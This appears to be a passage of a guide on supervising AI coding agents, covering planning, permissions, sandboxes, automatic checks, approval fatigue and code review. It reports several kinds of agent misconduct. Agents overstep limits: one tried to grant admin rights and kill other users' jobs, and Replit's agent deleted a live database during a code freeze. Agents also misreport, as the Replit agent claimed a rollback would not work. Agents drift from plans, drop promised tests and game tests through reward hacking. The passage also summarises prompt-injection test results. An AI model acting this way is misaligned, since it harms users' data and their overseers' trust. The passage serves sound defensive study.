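By these counts, an agent is well suited to the routine part of the date-library job, which is repetitive and easy to plan, but poorly suited to the time-zone rule, which is business logic. The counts for legacy code are a reason for caution about the whole job, although one of the observed developers said he had moved a project to a new interface framework in three days instead of two weeks and did not think he had found a bug since.

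All 13 observed developers kept control of the design, the code or both. Of the 11 who were doing more than debugging, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan that the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish his own. Two of the plans grew beyond 70 steps, but their developers never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The nine developers working within their own expertise reviewed every change. Three working outside theirs did not always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the program, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages.

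Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from the GitHub pages of AI projects, so most probably liked AI tools already. The respondents were also using 2025 models, and newer models can handle more complex work. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) gave newer models two feature requests for a real web application, each requiring changes to the database, the server code and the interface. All 48 attempts passed every test of the requested behaviour, including 16 that had no plan. The survey's counts for business logic are likely to stay accurate for longer, because even a better model has no access to what a company has promised its customers unless someone has written it down.

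Developers' willingness to delegate depends on more than what agents can do. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers placed 1,535 answers on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. The median answer was the middle level, where the AI produces the work but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. Developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning, where they saw mistakes as hard to reverse, and more in testing, code review and security checks, where verification is already part of the work. The more accountable they felt for a task, the less willing they were to let AI produce the work.

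How much autonomy developers give AI depends more on the developer than on the type of work. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, the type of work and everything else they measured explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and remaining differences between individuals explained another 42%. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they actually gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Each activity includes both easy and hard tasks, so developers may still adjust autonomy to the individual task. But these results suggest that a tool with one fixed level of autonomy will suit few of its users.

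### The seven stages of supervision

Developers have to supervise the tasks they delegate, and much of that supervision now happens during planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, a study led from KAIST in South Korea, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They then asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervise an agent.

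Where Sheridan had five stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn), Park and colleagues arrived at seven:

1. Plan: the developer sets the goals, limits and success criteria, often over several rounds with the agent.
2. Monitor: she watches the agent work and sometimes sends it a message.
3. Wait: she leaves it running and does something else.
4. Review: she checks the finished work.
5. Teach: she writes a follow-up prompt to correct it.
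6. Manual fix: she corrects the code herself.
7. Update assets: she records what she learned in files that guide later tasks.

Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act on a plan in plain language, so the developer teaches it while she plans, and only her corrections remain a separate stage. Agents also run long enough for her to walk away, so waiting and reviewing become separate from monitoring. Intervening is divided by who makes the correction. The change to learning has the largest consequences, because a developer who updates a file improves the agent's next attempt even if she remembers none of it, whereas Sheridan's supervisor improved her own understanding.

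Participants saw Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, which may have shaped their answers. To look beyond these 19 participants, Park and colleagues applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads (12,912 comments) posted between May and August 2026 in forums for Claude Code, Codex and experienced developers. They found three demands that appeared in several stages.

Developers had to keep the agent's work aligned with their intentions. Agents changed the criteria, added work nobody had requested, or drifted over a long series of corrections as each fix built on earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce quality in code that worked but was repetitive or hard to maintain. And they had to keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing most of. Some did this by reading along while the agent worked, and others by writing the trickiest parts themselves.

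They used three strategies to meet these demands. They put more effort into planning so that less would go wrong later. They shared the supervision with other agents, for example by having one agent review another's code and send problems back until none remained. They also turned corrections they kept repeating into reusable files and automatic checks.

Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most information about supervision, so the posters probably think about it more than most developers do. The study also did not measure whether any strategy works. Some posters reported that a tight plan lets an agent finish in one pass or run unattended for days, but experiments on planning have had more mixed results.

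### What a good plan contains

Claude Code, Codex and several other agents offer plan approval through a plan mode, in which the agent may read the code but not edit it. A good plan gives the agent the instructions it needs and lets the developer see quickly what she is agreeing to.

The plan should begin with goals and non-goals. Among the agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. A clear goal helps prevent misunderstanding, and a list of non-goals helps prevent unrequested changes. Non-goals can be as blunt as one Reddit poster's examples, "do not rewrite y" and "preserve z".

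The plan should list the files that the agent may change. Another poster wrote a "change contract" before each prompt, with the allowed files, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone. Ordinary software can check a list of files by comparing it with the files that actually changed.

Success criteria belong in the plan before work begins, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the agent has produced. A poster suggested the single line "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes." In Waypoint, a planning tool that Felder and colleagues built for Visual Studio Code, each phase of a plan ends in a checklist. Every item either names a command and its expected result or is marked for a person to judge, and the agent may not tick off those marked items.

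Splitting work into small units that the developer can test separately reduces the time lost to failures. Suppose a 60-minute job has a 30% chance of failing as a whole, so the expected rework is 18 minutes. If she splits it into six ten-minute units, each with a 6% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is still about 31%. But she has to redo only the units that fail, so the expected rework falls to 6 × 0.06 × 10 = 3.6 minutes. Splitting saves time as long as it adds less than about 14 minutes of specifying and reviewing. Each unit needs its own test, because the saving disappears if she cannot tell which one failed.

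Before starting, the agent should ask about anything it cannot learn from the code. Language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do, so a tool or a user has to prompt them to ask. Some developers on Reddit use a saved instruction that makes the agent interview them until it has no questions left, and others have a second model criticise the plan. In Waypoint, the agent must also label each assumption by its support: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a planned check, or nothing. For assumptions supported only by an outside source or by nothing, the plan must state what happens if they are wrong.

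Rules that apply to every task belong in a standing instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Huang and colleagues surveyed 99 developers, 18 of whom mentioned using standing rules, for instance to describe a project's conventions. One Reddit poster keeps a file of the agent's past mistakes and has the agent add to it.

However, the model may give an instruction file less weight as the session fills with other material, so a hook is safer for a rule that must always hold. A hook is a program that the tool runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. The developer of the booking service might put "use the new date library" in the instruction file and use a hook to run the date tests whenever a file that handles dates changes. She also has to delete outdated instructions, because advice about the old library will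 mislead the agent once that library is gone.

### A plan for the date library

For the booking service, the plan might read as follows.

- Goal: replace the old date library with the new one in the 40 files that use it. Customers should notice no change unless the developer has approved it.
- Non-goals: do not change the booking screens, the prices or the emails. Do not tidy neighbouring code.
- Files the agent may change: the 40 on the attached list, the tests, one new migration script and the project's list of dependencies. Ask before changing any other. Do not connect to the live database.
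- Open decision, for the developer only: when the clocks change, does a weekly booking on Mondays at nine stay at nine on the customer's clock, or fall exactly 168 hours after the last one? The agent reports what the service does now, with the file and line, and what the new library does by default. It does not choose.

The work comes in five units:

1. Write tests that record what the service does today, including weekly bookings that cross the clock changes in spring and autumn. Done when the tests pass with the old library.
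2. Replace the library in the files that only display or compare dates, ten files at a time, and keep storing dates in the old format. Done when all tests pass and no other file has changed.
3. After the developer has decided, replace the library in the code for repeating bookings. Done when the clock-change tests match her rule.
4. Write the migration script and the code that reads the new format, and run both on a copy of the data. Done when every converted date matches the original. The developer reviews the script and runs it on the live database herself.
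5. Remove the old library. Done when a search for its name finds nothing and all tests pass.

The tests come first because the existing ones do not cover a clock change. If the developer picks a rule that differs from what the service does today, she has to change one of the new tests on purpose, and the diff will show it. Units 1 and 2 do not depend on her decision, so the agent can work on them while she finds out what the business has promised.

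### How plans fail

Many plans are too vague in the places that matter, and a polished plan can hide this. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before building Waypoint. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or clicked through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One described a plan that relied on a connection blocked by a network restriction, which was mentioned only deep in another team's documentation.

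They then ran an experiment with 16 developers, half using Claude Code and half Codex. Each participant planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the agent's own plan mode. With Waypoint, participants could comment on a particular assumption or decision, reject it, or edit the plan directly. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary plan modes, and 15 corrections or additions to the software's required behaviour, compared with 7. They also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed on its own, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. This is a mixed result, especially as developers approve most plans anyway.

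Planning can also take more time than it saves. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary plan modes. By the delegation rule, ten extra minutes of planning on a 60-minute task are worthwhile only if they shorten the review or cut the chance of failure by about 16 percentage points. The agents also took longer to carry out the accepted plans with Waypoint, 21.7 minutes compared with 15.0, and their work cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

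In this experiment, the tests of requested behaviour showed no benefit from planning, since the attempts without a plan passed them too. The requests were clearly written, so a plan had less to settle. The tests also did not cover the interface, and one agent with an ordinary plan passed them all despite leaving out the web and mobile parts. Planning is probably worthwhile when the request leaves important choices open, as the booking service's does. A tool can reduce the effort by making plan mode easy to skip for small changes and by collapsing the details that only the agent needs. Waypoint also treats assumptions as accepted unless the developer rejects them, so she does not have to confirm each one.

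Agents may not follow even a good plan. After the experiment, Felder and colleagues checked the finished code for what participants had added to their plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 such commitments from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. Of the seven that agents dropped from ordinary plans, six concerned tests, final checks or staged delivery. The two groups contained different kinds of commitments, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why developers should not treat an accepted plan as proof of what the agent did.

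Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied drift on a larger scale, with 21,120 runs of a research agent on real software issues. The plan was a general four-phase routine of finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug with a test, fixing it, and checking the fix. They scored how closely each run followed the plan as the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and a fraction that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that only finds the code and fixes it covers two of the four phases, in order and with no additions, so it scores the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

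All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised the success rate of all four, probably because the original instructions lose influence as a session fills with file contents and error messages. Leaving a phase out of the plan often did more harm than having no plan, although one model lost many runs to malformed commands. The models were small or older, and the plan was a general routine rather than one written for a particular task, so the results may only partly apply to a current agent with a plan like the one for the date library.

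Besides repeating the plan, a tool can run each unit's test before the next unit begins and stop the agent when a file outside the list changes. But not every departure from the plan is an error. Liu and colleagues found issues that agents solved only without the plan. The plan had them write a test to reproduce the bug, but they wrote a wrong one and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. So the tool should usually ask the developer about a departure rather than block it. If the agent finds a 41st file that uses the old date library, it should stop and ask, and the developer will probably tell it to go ahead.

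## Granting permission for an agent's actions

The plan for the date library contains the line "Do not connect to the live database." An agent can read this line and still run a command that connects, because the plan only influences what the model requests. To limit the command itself, the developer needs controls that act when the agent requests it, while it runs, or after it finishes.

### How an agent asks to act

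The software that carries out a model's tool calls first compares each request with the developer's settings. It can then run the action, refuse it, show the developer a permission prompt, or pass the request to an automatic check, which replaces the developer's review and blocks the action if it looks risky.

Claude Code's version of this check is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the developer's own rules first. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action through. Reading files and editing files in the project folder then go ahead without review, apart from a few sensitive files. Almost everything else goes to the check. If the check blocks an action, the model receives a reason and can try another approach. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer instead of running the check,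 and it also prompts for file edits.

A permission prompt usually shows the command, file path or web address involved, often next to the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises judging the command or address itself, not only the explanation.

A developer's approval can cover more than the action she is asked about. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three durations for an approval in Copilot, the assistant in VS Code: once, for the session, or always. If she approves commands that begin with `npm run build`, the build script can run with any further arguments, but `npm run deploy` needs its own approval. If she approves an edit to one file and picks the folder option, her approval covers the whole Git repository that contains the file. A session approval applies again when she reopens the session, even a week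 later.

### Rules, sandboxes and undo

An allow rule is an approval that the developer writes in advance for a kind of command. A good rule is narrow. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two of the company's own, one for listing and viewing pull requests and one for three commands that inspect a cluster of servers. None of these commands changes anything. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` is much broader than it looks, because Python will run any program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One user had a standing approval for starting a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

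Deny rules are safer, and in Claude Code they hold even when the developer has turned off permission prompts. But they match the text of a command, so a rule against `rm`, which deletes files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

A sandbox closes this gap because the operating system enforces it, whatever the command looks like. The limits described in OpenAI's *Sandbox* apply to every program the agent starts, including test runners and package managers. By default, Codex can write only inside the project folder and the machine's temporary folders, and its commands have no network access, so a Python script that tries to upload a file fails.

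Approval and sandboxing are separate. A command that a developer approves in Copilot still can't write to a folder that the sandbox protects. Approving a command to run outside the sandbox grants much more access, so the developer should treat it as a different decision. Sandboxes also differ in what they block. Copilot's allows outbound network connections unless the developer restricts them. Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to its usual permission rules, unless the developer turns on a strict setting. Even in a sandbox, an agent can still delete the project folder it is working in.

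A programmer needs a way to undo an agent's changes. Version control can restore files to the last commit, so OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends starting each task with no uncommitted changes and committing often. It also recommends read-only access when Codex is started in a folder without version control. Some tools also keep checkpoints, which are saved states from earlier in the session. GitHub's *Command-line commands* describes an `/undo` command that rewinds the agent's last turn and reverts its file changes.

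Checkpoints can restore a developer's files, but they cannot undo actions outside those files, such as sending an email. Microsoft points out that stopping an agent does not reverse commands that have already finished. Reversing a deployment or a change to an online service requires that service's own recovery tools.

### Which control suits which action

The right control depends mainly on whether the developer can undo the action and whether its effects stay in her project or reach other people.

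| Action | Can she undo it? | Reach | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | Nothing to undo | Project | Allow; deny access to passwords and keys |
| Editing files under version control | Yes | Project | Allow; review the diff afterwards |
| Running tests and builds | Usually | Her machine, or less in a sandbox | Sandbox without network access |
| Deleting files outside version control | Often not | Her machine | Automatic check or prompt |
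| Downloading and installing packages | Partly | Her machine and its data | List of permitted sites, plus an automatic check |
| Publishing code, sending data or messages | No | Other people | Ask rule or deny rule |
| Deploying, or changing live data | Often not | Customers | Keep the credentials from the agent; a person acts |

Permissions can be riskier together than separately. An agent does no harm just by reading a password file or opening a network connection, but an agent that can do both can leak the password. Removing either ability removes that risk.

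An action's reach also depends on what it triggers. Many teams set up their repository so that a push to the main branch, which uploads new commits there, automatically releases the new version to customers. Claude Code's automatic check normally allows a push to any ordinary branch of the project's own repository, including the main one. This is reasonable for most projects, since the push alone changes nothing that customers see. In a repository with automatic releases, a push to the main branch belongs in the last row of the table, and the developer should add an ask rule for it or protect the branch on the server.

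Some edits also have wider effects than they appear to. A file in the `.git` folder can contain a script that runs at the next commit, outside the agent's session. Codex makes that folder read-only, and Claude Code sends changes to it for review even when it would accept an ordinary edit without review.

Anthropic has published examples from its own staff that fall in the lower rows of the table. In one, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. The automatic check stopped both. Neither person had asked for anything destructive, so a developer can't sort an agent's actions from her request alone.

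### The current settings in three tools

By late 2026, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot in VS Code all offered an automatic check, but only Claude Code started with it on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | Auto mode | Default Permissions | Manual permissions |
| When it asks the developer at that setting | After repeated blocks, or where an ask rule applies | Before leaving the sandbox | When no rule, saved approval or built-in default covers the action |
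| Automatic check | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions |
| Setting without ordinary prompts | Bypass permissions | Full Access | Allow all |
| Sandbox | Optional | On, except with Full Access | Optional, whatever the permission level |

The settings in the "without ordinary prompts" row have similar names but different effects. Full Access turns off the Codex sandbox as well as the prompts. Allow all skips the prompts in Copilot but leaves an active sandbox in place. Bypass permissions in Claude Code keeps the developer's deny rules, and by default it still stops recognised attempts to delete critical folders such as the home directory. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Another Claude Code setting, suited to unattended scripts, refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt.

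Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards asking users about fewer commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, and later versions default to it on every plan. Automated runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for health data. OpenAI has removed a Codex policy called "untrusted", under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* suggests a read-only sandbox with approval prompts as the restrictive alternative.

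Auto mode also affects direction, because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the developer's request depends on it. The line in the date-library plan that reserves the time-zone rule for the developer should therefore explicitly tell the agent to stop and ask. When Claude presents a plan, the first option for accepting it normally also starts auto mode, so a developer may review the plan carefully without considering the permission that comes with it.

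### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting permission prompts without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate for commands is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic check, which does not get tired, approved about 99% of the requests it reviewed. The 39% rejection rate for plans is not directly comparable, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting one in Claude Code often just means asking for changes. Still, developers evidently read plans closely enough to object to two in five, although Waypoint's interviews found that some developers skim them. A plan comes once per task and concerns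 something the developer cares about, whereas a shell command prompt may be the fortieth that hour.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they want to escape the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% with rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Too many prompts can therefore protect a developer less than a moderate number would, because she turns them off.

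A sandbox removes many approval prompts without this drawback. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic check allowed 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask. These ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

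### The planted-command study

To test how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text differed, so an approval did no harm.

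The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped the planted command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue can explain why the share of testers who caught the command fell from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% missed it early on. They may have been used to approving commands in their own work, or not understood this one. They may also have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, not the same people at different times.

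The test environment probably lowered the human score. A developer working on her own service knows which database is live and will be held responsible if it is lost. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The maker of the tool also ran the study, chose the commands and used the result to justify a change to its product. None of this makes it likely that ordinary developers catch 89%, but 13.6% may understate what a developer would catch in her own code.

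Anthropic also studied real use from May to June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating their severity and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial environment, but users picked the mode themselves. If they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if the prompts help.

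The planted commands make it possible to estimate when a prompt is worth the developer's time. It is worthwhile if the time she would lose to a harmful action, multiplied by the chance that the action is harmful and the chance that she stops it, exceeds the time she spends on the prompt. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds and one command in 10,000 is harmful. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a harmful command would have to set her back more than 100 hours on average to justify the prompts. If she is asked only about a narrow group of actions, of which one in 100 is harmful, the figure drops to about an hour. Prompts are therefore best kept for rare, risky actions, where she may also be more alert.

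### A person placed after the check

If developers and the check miss different commands, using both should catch much more than using either alone. Anthropic's figures show directly how much the misses overlap.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A person who reviews everything the check allows would have seen 116 dangerous commands and stopped six, about 5%. If her mistakes were unrelated to the check's, she would have stopped about 16, so the commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%,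 but even 11% would add little to the check.

But she would still have to answer nearly every prompt she answers now. In OpenAI's example, the check passed 713 of 720 requests, so a second reviewer would still have to read those 713.

The developer is more useful reviewing the commands that the check has blocked. She sees far fewer requests, and a much larger share of them deserve attention. She may also know something the check doesn't, for instance that the folder the agent is trying to delete is an old backup. But habitual approval is a risk here too, since the testers in the table had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check stopped, or 85%. If a tool turns each block into an ordinary prompt, a developer who approves out of habit will let most of the dangerous commands through. The study didn't tell testers that a command had been blocked or why, and that information would probably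 make them more careful.

Claude Code does not ask the developer about every blocked action. It notifies her and lists the action in a separate panel, where she can approve a retry. She can also clear many blocks by telling Claude to go ahead, but her message has to name the specific danger, such as the branch whose history a forced push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, so writing the message takes more thought than pressing Enter.

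### Objections to relying on the check

The check let through 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 11.0%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, draws attention to this figure, though he agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve everything. The human testers missed 86.4%, but comparing the two rates is fair only if people and the check face the same number of dangerous commands. A developer who no longer answers prompts will run agents for longer and perhaps several at once. With the check, she could face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That doesn't mean it takes nine times as many actions, let alone dangerous ones, but heavier use could still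 cancel out the check's advantage.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in content it reads, such as a web page or a software package. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

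Zero successes in 720 runs is a strong result, but it is limited evidence that the check works, because Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permissions bypassed, when 0.09% succeeded. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. If only the 72 separate scenarios are counted, the true success rate for attacks in new scenarios of this kind could still be around 4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation and has decided to focus on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Trębacz and colleagues, writing about their own check, say OpenAI does not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. A sandbox without network access would limit the damage when a hidden instruction gets through.

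The last objection is that developers who never see a prompt lose the habit of looking at what the agent does. Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch a system are badly placed to take over when something goes wrong, and the same applies to developers who don't even watch. But most testers had stopped looking even when they were shown prompts. Routine prompts for shell commands also teach little, and developers can learn more from effort elsewhere in their work.

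If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the developer is again prompted for permission. This is a sensible trigger, since repeated blocks mean either that the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or that the check misunderstands the project. But the developer then has to judge a hard case without having followed the session, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. She would do better to read the list of blocked actions before approving anything.

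Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro leaves it when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, and Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set it not to approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the feature, so they are little evidence of how often auto mode fails. They are more useful as examples of the actions that satisfied users still control themselves, which are those that affect other people and are hard to undo.

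### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin's standing instructions to the agent included "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

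When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That tells us little about the cause, since a model can generate a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate. Its statement about recovery was worse, because Lemkin might have acted on it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data himself. A developer in his position should check the database's recovery tools before relying on an agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered.

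Lemkin had stated his limits in words, as many careful users do. Some tools now give such instructions more force. Claude Code's automatic check treats an instruction like "don't push" as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts it. But the check rereads the conversation each time, so it can miss an instruction if the tool has condensed a long session and dropped that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must hold.

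Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation is the most important of these changes, because an agent with no connection to the live data cannot delete it by mistake, even if the agent ignores every instruction and the user approves every prompt.

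### Permissions for the migration

Most of the date-library job needs no permission prompts. The developer commits her work, creates a branch and installs the new library herself, so the agent's network access can stay off. Inside the sandbox, the agent can then read the code, edit the 40 files and run the tests as often as needed. If it makes bad changes, she can discard the branch.

Writing the migration script is also just an edit. Since the script converts only dates, the developer can remove customers' names and addresses from the copy of the data before the trial run. A deny rule or a sandbox setting should keep the agent from reading any file that contains the live database's password.

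Under the plan, the developer runs the command on the live data herself. A permission prompt would be a poor substitute, because the command may differ from the trial run by a single address and would look almost exactly like one she had approved ten minutes earlier. Claude Code's check blocks production migrations by default, which makes it a useful second barrier, but it lets through one dangerous command in nine. That is too weak to be the only protection against an action that could move every customer's bookings. It is stronger protection that the agent has no password for the live data. The developer also needs to find out whether a push to the main branch releases the service and runs its migrations automatically. If it does, the agent could change the live data without connecting to it, and she should require her own approval for the push.

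The developer can also make the date migration easier to undo. Instead of overwriting each stored date, the script can write the converted date beside the old one, and the service can save both formats for every new booking. If the new dates turn out to be wrong, she switches the service back to the old ones and loses no bookings. Since an error in the time-zone rule may appear only when the clocks change, she should keep the old dates at least until the next change has passed.

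## Reviewing and correcting the code an agent returns

Keeping the live database's password from the agent protects the customers' bookings but does not improve the code the agent writes. When the agent finishes, the developer has a summary, a set of passing tests and a long diff, and she has to decide whether to merge the branch.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee the agents they use at work. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants. Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents daily. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern older models.

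The researchers found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before they give the agent a task, for example with deny lists and instruction files. They work out a plan with the agent. They watch it run, and sometimes stop it. Afterwards they check and correct the result. This division is coarser than Park and colleagues' seven stages, and it partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run.

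Participants rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because they delegated small tasks, which one participant said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute". A developer loses little by checking a one-minute task only at the end. In a two-hour task, a mistake in the first ten minutes can affect everything that follows, but nobody can watch a log attentively for that long. Participants who noticed trouble during a run mostly noticed that it was taking unusually long. Having the agent stop between the units of a plan is more dependable, because the developer then reviews a finished piece of work.

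Most of the checking therefore happens at the end, and participants found it hard for two reasons. They had not written the code and knew it only superficially; one spent "quite a bit of time" understanding it before she could change even a font size. They also had to restart the review after every correction, because an agent fixing one thing may change several others.

### Shortcuts in review

Participants coped with these difficulties by taking four shortcuts: treating the plan as proof of what the agent did, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming, and trusting the agent where they lacked knowledge. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to the amount of code. That is fair, but some of the shortcuts are much more reliable than others.

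Relying on the agent's plan is the weakest way to review its code. In the Waypoint experiment, the steps that agents skipped in ordinary plans were mostly tests, final checks and staged delivery, and a reviewer who trusts the plan will tend to assume those steps took place. The plan is still useful as a list of things to look for in the diff.

Skimming catches some faults. One participant reads the name and inputs of every function before he shares the code, and asks the agent whether the ones that look out of place are needed. This can expose surplus code, and a quick look at the list of files can expose a missing one. Skimming will not catch a wrong time-zone rule, because adding seven days and adding 168 hours look equally sensible. The same participant also compared the agent's actions with its stated reasons, but this is no better, since a model can give a plausible reason for a bad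 change.

A newcomer to a programming language can't easily tell correct code from code that only looks correct. One participant understandably trusted the agent when he shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Ten minutes would be better spent running the unfamiliar part on a case with a known answer. The developer of the booking service may know nothing about the new date library, but she can use it to compute the date one week after a Monday in late October and check that the result is the following Monday.

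Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they are wrong on the same questions, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. On the Monday bookings, two agents that don't know what the business promised its customers could both guess and still give the same answer.

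### When passing tests carry weight

Tests deserve more trust than other shortcuts for reviewing code, such as reading the agent's plan, because they run the code. But an agent can pass a test without doing the task. It can hard-code the expected answer, edit the test, or skip the check. Researchers call this reward hacking.

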